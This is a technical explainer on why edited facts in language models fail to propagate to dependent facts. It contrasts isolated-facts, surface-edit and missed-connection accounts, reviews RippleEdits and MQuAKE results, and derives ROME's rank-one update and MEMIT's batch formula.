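# Why edited facts fail to spread in language models: isolated associations, surface edits or integrated knowledge the edit misses

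## The problem and the three explanations

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that one fact replaces another. It is useful because facts change after training, models learn some errors, and retraining a large model to fix a single fact is expensive. An editor takes a fact in three parts (a subject, a relation and an object) and tries to change only the object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an editor called ROME. The paper's project page demonstrates ROME by changing "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", which has become the field's stock example.

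The edit works well when a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. If the prompt is about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the edited model treats the destination as Rome, and if the prompt asks what is nearby, the model suggests places in Rome. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried the same edit with prompts that leave out the words "Eiffel Tower", and found that the model then behaved as if it had not been edited. When prompted about Rome, it talked about the Colosseum, and when prompted about Paris, it still put the Eiffel Tower in Paris.

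A person who learned that the tower stands in Rome would also conclude that it is in Italy and that its ticket sellers speak Italian. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes the ripple effect of an edit, meaning everything the model has to add, alter or drop so that its knowledge matches the edited world. Other facts, such as the tower's height, should stay the same.

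For other facts, nobody can say what should change after an edit. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, perhaps an Italian firm built it, but Gustave Eiffel's company still did if the tower was moved there last year. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of many possible worlds, and add that a typical edit request comes with no source or context to help choose among them. The problem also affects evaluation. The rater instructions in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) include, as an example of consistency with the edit, a passage that places the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where the tower stands, beside it in Rome. It would be just as reasonable to assume that the park stayed in Paris.

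A *ripple failure* occurs when the model gives the edited fact correctly but does not update a fact that clearly depends on it. For example, it may place the tower in Rome, and Rome in Italy, but still place the tower in France. Such failures are common. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that direct edits typically succeed more than 90 percent of the time, while success on ripple effects rarely exceeds 50 percent even on the easiest task of a standard benchmark.

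### What happens inside the model

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector for each token, its *hidden state*. The hidden states pass through a stack of *layers*, and every layer adds two contributions to each of them:

*h*(*i*, *l*) = *h*(*i*, *l* − 1) + *a*(*i*, *l*) + *m*(*i*, *l*)

Here *h*(*i*, *l*) is the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l*, *a* is the contribution of attention, and *m* is the contribution of the MLP layer. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The *MLP layer* processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

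Meng and colleagues propose that MLP layers in the middle of the stack act as a store of keys and values. In their account, when the model processes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the hidden state at the last token of the tower's name serves as the key. The value is information about the tower, which attention in later layers carries to the end of the prompt. *But is it really in Rome* points out that the model processes "Tower" before "is in", so it has to retrieve many of the tower's properties at once and leave the selection to later layers.

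There are two broad ways to change a fact. *Fine-tuning* continues the model's training on sentences that state the new fact, adjusting weights wherever this makes "Rome" more probable. A *locate-then-edit method* selects MLP weights associated with the subject and computes a change to those alone. ROME rewrites one MLP layer, while its successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several. Both approaches mainly optimize for a high probability of "Rome" after the sentence about the tower. Neither, in its basic form, sets a target for what the model should compute when the tower's location is a step towards another answer.

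Researchers look inside edited models with three main tools.

*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with one from another run or layer, then lets the computation continue. If the answer changes, the replaced state helped produce the original answer. For example, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) takes an entity's layer-5 hidden state from one context and substitutes it for the same entity's state in another, to test whether the model still reaches the right answer.

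The *logit lens* computes output scores from a middle-layer hidden state as if it were the final one. It can show that "Paris" still ranks high in the middle layers of a model that outputs "Rome".

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. Both probes and the logit lens can pick up information that the model never uses, so neither is enough on its own to establish a cause.

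### Three accounts of the failure

The explanations differ most clearly on *two-hop questions*, which require two facts in sequence. To answer "Which country contains the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?", a model needs the tower's city and then that city's country. The city is the *bridge entity*, which is needed for the answer but doesn't appear in the question. After the edit, the bridge entity should be Rome.

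On the **isolated-facts account**, the model stores each fact as a separate lookup. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", "the Eiffel Tower is in France" and "the famous tower in Paris is the Eiffel Tower" are three entries. An edit to one works as intended but doesn't change the other two, because the entries aren't connected. Meng and colleagues concede a version of this, saying that the model stores a fact and its reversal separately, so changing both takes two edits.

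Some recent work suggests that the fragmentation can go further. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained small models on English text encoded in up to eight vocabularies with no tokens in common. The models largely relearned English for each vocabulary, although they could in principle have learned it once and reused it. With eight vocabularies, a model of 42 million parameters needed about five times as many training steps to reach the same performance. The experiment was designed as a worst case, since ordinary text offers many clues that two passages concern the same thing. It shows that training can leave parallel copies of the same content, but not how often this happens with facts about landmarks.

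Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, studied a case closer to editing. They took facts a model could already state and searched for small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that supported each fact in one question format, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a two-hop question. They found such sets in all four models they tested. With facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the set for one format cut accuracy on that format by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy fell by at most 8 percent on the same facts in other formats and on other facts in the same format. An edit fitted to a plain question could therefore miss the weights the model uses when the fact is one step in a longer question. Still, this is a separation between formats of a single fact, whereas the isolated-facts account requires a separation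 between different facts. They also found that the sets for some formats partly overlap.

In the **surface-edit account**, the edit is at fault. The model produces the new object, but the old knowledge remains, and whatever depends on the tower's location still uses it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, make this idea testable by defining an edit as superficial if the model gives the new object in reply to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. In their example, an edited model no longer names Joe Biden as president of the United States, but does so again when the prompt opens by asking whether Biden is the president. Similarly, a model with a superficial edit to the tower's location would answer "Rome" to the plain prompt but "Paris" when text mentioning Paris came first.

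The **missed-connection account** takes the opposite view of storage, that a model's knowledge is connected through shared representations. When an unedited model reads "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands", it forms a hidden state much like the one it forms for "Paris", and later layers use that state to retrieve the country, the language or the river. The edit makes "Rome" likely at the output without changing this intermediate state. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues most plainly that fine-tuning stores the new fact as a word to output, whereas the second step of a two-hop question needs a representation of the entity as input. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, offer a variant in which the model has a usable representation of the new fact, but in layers from which the reasoning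 does not retrieve it. Both versions imply that the mechanism for drawing consequences is intact but receives the wrong input.

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) used MEMIT to make this same edit, moving the tower from Paris to Rome, in the small model Gemma-2-2B, and compared the internal features that contributed to the answer before and after. The features whose role changed included detectors for the two city names and some for the history and geography around them, so even a narrow edit affects more than one word. But *Circuit-Diff* examined the model as it completed the edited sentence, and a model about to produce "Rome" may well activate many Roman associations without using any of them to answer a question about the tower's country. The tool used to read the features had also been fitted to the unedited model, and it described the edited one noticeably less well.

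The accounts lead to different expectations on four points:

| | Isolated facts | Surface edit | Missed connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the unedited model combine two facts without writing out the steps? | Rarely, unless its training text already contained the answer | No commitment | Often |
| Is "Paris" still recoverable after the edit? | From other entries, but not from the edited one | Yes, even for the edited question | Yes, in the middle representation that later steps read |
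| Does putting Rome's representation in the middle restore "Italy"? | No | Only if the old knowledge acts through that point | Yes |
| Does broader training spread the new fact? | Only to consequences that the training text covers | Yes, if it displaces the old knowledge | Yes, also to consequences the text never mentions, once the shared representation changes |

The row on replacing the middle representation needs careful reading, because inserting the model's own state for Rome is much like typing "Rome" into the prompt, and a store of isolated entries could still answer a question about Rome. A successful replacement therefore counts against the isolated-facts account mainly when we also have evidence that the unedited model combines facts on its own, through the same kind of state.

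### The model's storage and the editor's reach

The isolated-facts account is about how the model stores knowledge, so its truth doesn't depend on any edit. The surface-edit account is about what the edit changed. The missed-connection account combines both kinds of claim, that shared representations exist and that this particular edit did not reach them. All three accounts can therefore be true of the same model. It might store a fact and its reversal separately, use a shared representation to get from a city to its country, and still have "Paris" in some late attention head after the edit.

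For the same reason, an edit's failure to spread is, by itself, weak evidence about how the model is organised. The model would give the same wrong answer, "The tower is in France", whichever explanation is right. For example, *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026) wrote new facts into an added memory module and then asked two-hop questions about them. The model answered 13 of 50 correctly, and 27 of 50 once the prompt supplied the bridge entity. An advocate of isolated facts can take this as proof that the entries respond only to direct queries. An advocate of missed connections can reply that the second step works far better once it gets the right input, as that explanation predicts.

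Comparing different edits on the same model helps more, because it holds the model's original storage fixed. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*. Facts inserted with AlphaEdit did not carry over to related questions, but facts inserted by synthetic document finetuning (training on many generated documents that all presuppose the new fact) often did. The edit must therefore cause at least part of the failure. It is harder to say how much, because the documents also spell out background and implications that a model with isolated entries could have learned one by one.

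*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also gives a mathematical reason to distinguish storage from reach. An edit request specifies the model's behaviour on one target sentence. The training objective gives no weight to a question about the tower's country, because that question is not in the request. Many different edited models could therefore fit the target sentence perfectly and give different answers about the country. Which one an editor produces depends on the weights it can change, how the optimisation runs, and how the model was organised before the edit.

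Ye and colleagues raise a fourth possibility, that the test itself causes some of the failure by suppressing an ability the edited model has. The usual evaluation gives the model the opening of a sentence, such as "The country that contains the city where the Eiffel Tower stands is", and checks whether the right answer comes next. When they applied several older editing methods to recent models and asked them complex questions in an ordinary chat, a high proportion of the replies took the new fact into account. A model that answers at length can write "Rome" first and then continue from its own text, so it no longer has to work out the bridge entity in its middle layers without writing it down.

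That cannot be the whole explanation, because the format does not help every edit. *EngramEdit* (2026) compares direct answers with step-by-step answers on 3,000 questions that chain two, three or four facts. Reasoning in steps substantially improved results for the paper's own editor, but it lowered accuracy at every chain length for three other methods, including a constrained form of fine-tuning.

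## Measuring the failure: RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Most published numbers on ripple failures come from two 2023 benchmarks. RippleEdits (Cohen and colleagues, 2023) is built around single edits and the facts closest to them, while *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from chains of facts and edits one or more links.

### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. They took three groups of triples: recently added facts, facts about randomly chosen entities, and facts about entities with much-viewed Wikipedia pages. A recent fact can serve as an edit unchanged, because the older models being tested had not seen it. For the other two groups, they made up false facts by replacing the object with another of the same type, such as making London the capital of France. The paper reports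 a total of about 5,000 edits, although its breakdown adds up to 4,000.

Cohen and colleagues wrote templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations. From these, a program generated roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit, all within two steps of the edited fact. (The rules also settle what ought to follow from an edit, which is sometimes open to dispute.)

The questions fall under six criteria. In the paper's running example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last two columns of the table show accuracy, in percent, for edits about popular entities in LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters. One column is for ROME, and the other is for stating the new fact in the prompt.

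| Criterion | Example question | Expected answer | ROME | Fact in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization: a fact that follows by rule | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Now include Prince | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I: the edit plus a fact about the new object | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now include member of parliament | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II: another subject that leads to the edited fact | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now include Carminowe | 16.2 | 67.6 |
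| Subject aliasing: another name for the subject | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Now include Carminowe | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation: other objects of the same relation | Who are Prince's siblings besides Carminowe? | Still include Tyka Nelson | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity: other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | Still Mattie Shaw | 20.6 | 78.0 |

ROME averages 49.4 over the six criteria, but that includes two scores of 100, and the other four average only 24. Scores also depend heavily on the entity being edited. With ROME on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8 percent for random entities and 5.5 percent for popular ones.

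These figures leave out many of the benchmark's questions. Cohen and colleagues keep an edit only if the edited model states the new fact, and keep a question only if the unedited model already knew the facts behind it. For example, a model that never knew Carminowe's profession can't give it as the profession of Prince's sibling, and this shouldn't count as a ripple failure. For GPT-J, about a third of the questions remained for recent and random edits, and 76 percent for popular ones.

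Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) point out in *PropMEND* that the filter gives each model a different test set. They dropped it so that all their methods faced the same questions. Without the filter, however, a model can also fail a question because it never knew the related facts, and they note that many RippleEdits questions concern obscure entities that the base model knows little about. Filtered and unfiltered scores are therefore not comparable.

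### MQuAKE

Zhong and colleagues also drew on Wikidata, but collected chains of two, three or four facts in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. In one chain, Andrew Stanton created WALL-E, Pixar employs Stanton, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. The benchmark makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E and moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. Since Watt worked for that university, the answer to "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator?" changes from Emeryville to Beijing.

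The main part of the benchmark has 9,218 such counterfactual cases, each with one to four edits. A second part has 1,868 cases based on real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as a new British prime minister. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact. ChatGPT then wrote three versions of each question, and a model passes if it gets any of them right.

The original GPT-J results on the counterfactual part, in percent, are now mainly of historical interest. MEND is an editor that uses a separately trained network to make a fine-tuning update more targeted.

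| | States the edited fact | States every fact in the chain | Answers the multi-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 100 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 |

The MEMIT row shows the failure most clearly. After the edits, the model could state every fact in the chain in 91 percent of cases, but it correctly answered the question that joins them in only 7 percent. On the real-world changes, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered such questions correctly in 0.3 percent of cases.

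The right baseline for an edited model is the unedited model's 40.5 percent, not 100. GPT-J could recall every link in these chains and still failed most of the questions, so an edit that worked exactly like the model's original knowledge should score about 40 percent. The average also hides differences between chain lengths. When the prompt had the model write out its steps, ROME scored 37.3 percent on two-hop questions, close to the unedited model's 39.5, but only 10.0 percent on three-hop questions.

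MQuAKE also had a flaw that affects some published results. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that in 998 of the standard subset's 3,000 cases, an edit from another case made the official answer wrong. This matters when a method applies or retrieves all the edits together, and less when each case is tested separately, as in the table above. Zhong and colleagues released a corrected subset in September 2024.

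### Stating the new fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues compared the weight editors with a simple alternative, *in-context editing*, which leaves the weights unchanged and starts the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. On LLaMA, it averaged between 81 and 83 percent across the three groups of edits, compared with 49 to 61 percent for ROME.

Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, repeated the comparison with newer methods on GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 100 edits throughout. The retrieval method looks up the new fact and puts it in the prompt. WISE stores edits in a side memory and determines for each query whether to use it. Singh's own system, INLAY, leaves the model frozen and stores edits in a separate table. When a question seems to match an entry, INLAY makes the model output the stored answer word for word.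 "Changed" is accuracy on facts the edit should alter, and "kept" is accuracy on facts it should leave alone, both in percent.

| | GPT-J changed | GPT-J kept | GPT-J overall | Qwen changed | Qwen kept | Qwen overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 45.7 | 27.6 | 39.6 | 45.3 | 40.8 | 43.8 |
| WISE | 47.7 | 7.3 | 34.3 | 5.1 | 32.5 | 14.2 |
| INLAY | 31.3 | 5.1 | 22.5 | 34.6 | 17.0 | 28.7 |
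| AlphaEdit | 17.0 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| ROME | 16.6 | 6.3 | 13.1 | 16.5 | 10.7 | 14.5 |
| Unedited model | 2.6 | 17.0 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 37.2 | 15.2 |

Retrieval has the best overall score on both models. All the scores are low by the standards of 2023, probably because many questions concern facts the models never knew. Unedited GPT-J, for example, gets only 17 percent of the "kept" questions right. On Qwen, ROME does slightly worse overall than no edit, because it damages more than it updates. The WISE row should be read with some caution, because its edits accumulated during the test while the other methods started afresh for each one. Singh also warns that a setting in EasyEdit, a widely used editing toolkit, restores the original weights before the edit call returns, so any test run afterwards scores the unedited model.

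At least one result goes in the other direction. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in-context editing scored 26.1 percent on RippleEdits with GPT-J, against 48.4 for ROME and 50.2 for MEMIT. This is weak evidence, because the ROME and MEMIT figures are identical to those Cohen and colleagues had published for popular edits, so the three scores may not come from the same questions. Cohen and colleagues left GPT-J out of their in-context comparison because too few of its edits passed their filter.

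Liu and colleagues offer a cleaner test. They wrote short stories about fictional people and real, well-known things. In one example, a person was born in one country and retired to another, and the questions asked for the currency or capital of those countries. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 63.1 percent of the questions correctly with the story in the prompt, 12.0 percent after further training on the story, and 16.0 percent after a MEMIT edit.

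The prompt result shows that the model can reason from a fact it is given, but not how it stores its own facts. Even a model that stored facts as isolated entries could supply the country once the prompt mentions "Rome". The result therefore does not establish that the model's knowledge is well connected and that weight edits fail to connect to it.

The result somewhat weakens a simple form of the surface-edit account. In-context editing leaves all of the old knowledge in the weights, and the model still often answers correctly, so the survival of "Paris" there can't be enough to cause a ripple failure. The account also has to explain why the model falls back on the old fact after a weight edit, when it often uses the new fact if given it in a prompt.

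### Two kinds of multi-hop question

Suppose again that an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and consider two questions:

- In which city is the most famous tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company?
- Which country contains the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?

The answer to the first question is "Rome", the word the edit trained the model to produce, but the question never names the Eiffel Tower, so the model has to work out which tower is meant. The second question names the tower, but Rome is only the bridge entity, and the answer, "Italy", doesn't appear in the edit. Shi separates the two kinds of question and finds that some editors do better on the first kind and others on the second.

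Fine-tuned models correctly answered 81 to 89 percent of the questions that end in the new object, but only about 30 percent of the bridge questions. The unedited models correctly answered 51 to 54 percent of the same bridge chains with their original facts. Models edited with AlphaEdit correctly answered 2 to 12 percent of questions when the edited subject was the unnamed middle item, and 46 to 53 percent of bridge questions. These results fit how the methods work, since fine-tuning makes the new word likely in many contexts, while AlphaEdit ties the change to the subject's name and has little effect if the name is missing.

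An average over both kinds of question mostly reflects how many of each the benchmark contains. In Shi's two-hop test set from MQuAKE, 241 of 300 cases end in the new object. Fine-tuning therefore averages 67 to 71 percent and AlphaEdit 10 to 19 percent, although AlphaEdit is clearly better at the bridge questions. The average can also make an editor seem to have learned to reason. CaKE, which adds practice questions written by another language model to the fine-tuning data, raised the overall score on Qwen2.5-7B from 71 to 75 percent, but it scored 27 percent on bridge questions, compared with 30 percent for plain fine-tuning.

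He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found the same problem with ROME on GPT-J. After an edit to layer 5, the model scored 28.3 percent on bridge questions and 3.9 percent on questions that end in the new object, so the average of 16.1 percent is far from both. Writing the same fact into six layers almost doubled the average, to 31.6 percent. The whole gain came from questions that end in the new object, where the score rose to 39.8 percent, while the score on bridge questions fell to 23.3 percent. Some of that gain may not come from reasoning, because the six-layer edit also made the model much worse at leaving unrelated facts alone, which suggests that it was producing the new object where it didn't belong.

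RippleEdits also mixes two kinds of question. The answer to a Compositionality II question is always the new object, while a Compositionality I question uses the new object as a bridge to the answer. Liu and colleagues found that the sentence stating the edit already contains the answer to every Compositionality II question but to only 11.7 percent of Compositionality I questions. After all its weights were trained on that sentence, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.3 percent on Compositionality II questions but 10.4 percent on Compositionality I questions, no better than the 11.0 percent it scored before the edit.

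INLAY's scores support the same conclusion. It can only return a stored answer and, as Singh says, cannot combine it with anything else. It still got 31 to 35 percent of the "changed" questions right, about twice ROME's score. Most of its correct answers must come from questions whose answer is the new object itself.

The contrast is less consistent for ROME in the original RippleEdits results. On GPT-J, ROME did better on Compositionality I for popular edits (44.1 against 21.0 percent) but better on Compositionality II for recent ones (50.5 against 29.5 percent). Question type explains a lot, but the choice of facts clearly matters too.

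### Why low scores fit all three accounts

Zhong and colleagues concluded from their results that editing methods were "hard coding" new facts into the model instead of integrating them. This is a reasonable description of the edits, but it leaves open whether the model had any connected knowledge to integrate the facts into.

All three accounts predict a drop in accuracy after fine-tuning, even on bridge questions alone, but none is precise enough to predict its size. The isolated-facts account also has to explain why unedited models answer about half of these questions correctly. It can if the combined facts already appeared in their training text.

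The wrong answers are a little more informative. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME. The model repeated the original answer in only 20 to 27 percent of them, and otherwise declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. But the sample included questions whose original answer is still correct, where repeating it could not count as a failure. The share of repeated answers is probably higher among failures on questions whose answers the edit should change, so the low figure is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that the old fact persists. Shi found that fine-tuned models often gave the new object itself on bridge questions, for example "Japan" when asked for a head of state. This made up 25 to 56 percent of their mistakes on those questions. It fits equally well with a surface edit, which taught the model a word, and with a missed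 connection, where the model never took the second step.

Even a large improvement can be interpreted in more than one way. PropMEND, an editor developed by Liu and colleagues, trains a separate network to reshape each update so that the edited model can answer questions about the fact's consequences. It scored 64.0 percent on their stories about fictional people, level with putting the story in the prompt. The score fell to 17.7 percent with entities and relations that the network had not seen in training. The higher score can be taken as evidence for missed connections, since it suggests that a weight update can put a fact where later steps will use it. But the drop is compatible with isolated facts, because the network may have learned to write in only the particular consequences it was trained on.

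## Editing a lookup keyed to the subject: ROME and its successors

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit do better on questions that name the edited subject than on questions that leave it out, mostly because of how they compute an edit. That computation starts from an idea about what MLP layers do.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

An MLP layer multiplies a token's hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple function that turns negative results into zero, and multiplies what remains by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the two matrices work together as a memory. For a hidden state *x*, the output of a layer with *n* units is a sum:

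*MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ*

Each key *kᵢ* is a row of the first matrix, each value *vᵢ* is a row of the second, and *f* is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. If *x* points in roughly the same direction as a key *kᵢ*, the coefficient *f(x · kᵢ)* is large and the layer adds a large multiple of *vᵢ*.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They picked 160 keys at random, collected for each key the 25 training passages that gave it the largest coefficients, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

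In the upper layers, the values also carried some information about the next word. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary. In up to 3.5 percent of cases, the top-ranked word was the one that followed the passage that most strongly activated the key, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

This does not imply that each fact has its own entry. The keys in the study were patterns in text, few of which resembled the subject of a fact, and the layer's output blended many values. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the key-value pairs in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the word the whole layer favoured was not the top word of any single value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula and describes knowledge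 retrieval as only "one interpretation" of it.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues wanted to know which hidden states a model relies on when it recalls a fact. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching and needs three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every hidden state.
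2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer.

If restoring a hidden state makes the probability of "Seattle" recover, that state carried information that the answer depends on. The size of the recovery is the state's *indirect effect*.

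Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring only the layer 15 hidden state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. States at the end of the prompt also had large effects, unsurprisingly, since the model produces its answer there.

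Restoring the MLP contributions at the last token of the name recovered 6.6 points, and restoring the attention contributions there recovered 1.6. Both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's contribution made almost no difference. When the researchers held the MLP contributions at their corrupted values, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect. The low-layer states therefore seem to act through the MLP layers above them.

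Meng and colleagues took these results as evidence that the middle MLP layers store facts, and conjectured that any of those layers could hold a given fact equally well. The pattern has exceptions. When the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and its answer for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric did not depend on the token "Electric".

### How ROME computes an edit

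ROME changes *W*, the second matrix of a single MLP layer. The formulas below treat *W* as a store in its own right. From here on, "key" means what it does for Meng and colleagues, the whole list of coefficients *k* that the layer computes for one token. Geva and colleagues use the word for a fixed row of the first matrix. The value is now *Wk*, the vector that the layer then adds to the hidden state. Suppose the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome.

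ROME first computes the tower's key, *k∗*. It puts the tower's name after 50 short pieces of random text, reads the coefficients at the last token of the name, and averages them. The average contains no information about the relation in the prompt, so the key identifies only the tower.

Next, ROME searches for a new value, *v∗*. This is a vector that would make "Rome" likely after "The Eiffel Tower is in" if the layer produced it at the last token of the name. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

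What remains is to find a new matrix *W′* that turns *k∗* into exactly *v∗* while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible. Let the columns of *K* be the keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of *V* their values. Meng and colleagues assume that *W* is the best fit between them in the least-squares sense, which means that

*WKKᵀ = VKᵀ*

They write *C* for *KKᵀ* and estimate it from Wikipedia text. It records which directions are common among ordinary keys. Minimising the squared error of *W′K* against *V*, subject to *W′k∗ = v∗*, gives a similar equation with one extra term, in which *Λ* is an unknown vector:

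*W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ*

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves *(W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ*, and therefore *W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ*. The condition *W′k∗ = v∗* then determines *Λ*, and the full update is

*W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)*

The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one, which gives Rank-One Model Editing its name. Multiplying the update by any other key *k* shows what the edit does to it:

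*W′k − Wk = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)*

The vector *v∗ − Wk∗* is the same for every key. The fraction is a number that measures how much *k* overlaps with the tower's key, and it equals 1 for the tower's key. So the edit can only shift other values along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends only on the overlap.

### A two-dimensional example

Real keys have thousands of components, but two are enough to show the effect. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, so the layer returns each key unchanged and the overlap is an ordinary dot product. The tower's key is *k∗* = (1, 0), and its new value should be *v∗* = (0, 1).

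Before the edit, the tower's value is (1, 0), so the value must change by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) and adding the result to *W* gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Overlap with the tower's key | Value before | Value after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (−0.6, 0.6) |
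| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The edit spreads to other keys according to how much they overlap with the edited key, not according to logic. Suppose that the key for Blackpool Tower, which has a similar name and history, is (0.6, 0.8). Its value shifts 60 percent as far as the Eiffel Tower's, although nothing about Blackpool should change. Suppose also that the model forms the key (0, 1) at the end of "the iron landmark on the Champ de Mars". The value for this key doesn't change, although the phrase describes the Eiffel Tower.

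A more realistic *C* changes which keys count as overlapping. If its rows are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the overlap of (0.6, 0.8) falls to 0.2, while that of (0, 1) becomes −0.5, so the value for (0, 1) now moves in the opposite direction. The squared disturbance, averaged over ordinary keys, is a quarter smaller than if ROME ignored *C*. The correction limits the total damage, but *C* contains only statistics about keys, not information about which facts follow from which.

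The example stops at the output of one layer. In the full model, every question that names the tower produces roughly the key *k∗* and so retrieves the new value *v∗*, whether the question is about the city, the country or the architect. Later layers extract the answer from that value. If *v∗* resembles the value the model would hold for a building in Rome, the model may also answer "Italy" when asked for the country.

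Some evidence suggests that the new value can carry more than one word. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie's field was medicine instead of physics. The edited model then wrote that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still gave the original field for another physicist, Robert Millikan. These are only a few sample texts, but they would be hard to explain if ROME had just attached the word "medicine" to Curie's name.

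### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit change

ROME writes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes many at once. It still takes each key from the last token of the subject's name. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the main difference in the mathematics is that ROME requires *W′k∗* to equal *v∗* exactly, whereas MEMIT treats any gap between them as an error to balance against the disturbance of old keys. This gives one formula for a whole batch:

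*W′ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹*

The columns of *K₁* are the new keys, the columns of *R* are the required changes to their values, and *C₀* is a scaled version of *C*. When *C₀* is the identity in the two-dimensional example, the tower's value moves only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). A smaller *C₀* gives the old keys less weight and brings the result closer to *v∗*.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. It searches for a target hidden state at the highest layer of a chosen range, then edits the layers from lowest to highest. At each step, it divides the remaining difference from the target equally among the layers not yet edited. With three layers, the lowest supplies a third of the change, the next supplies half of the rest, and the highest supplies what is left.

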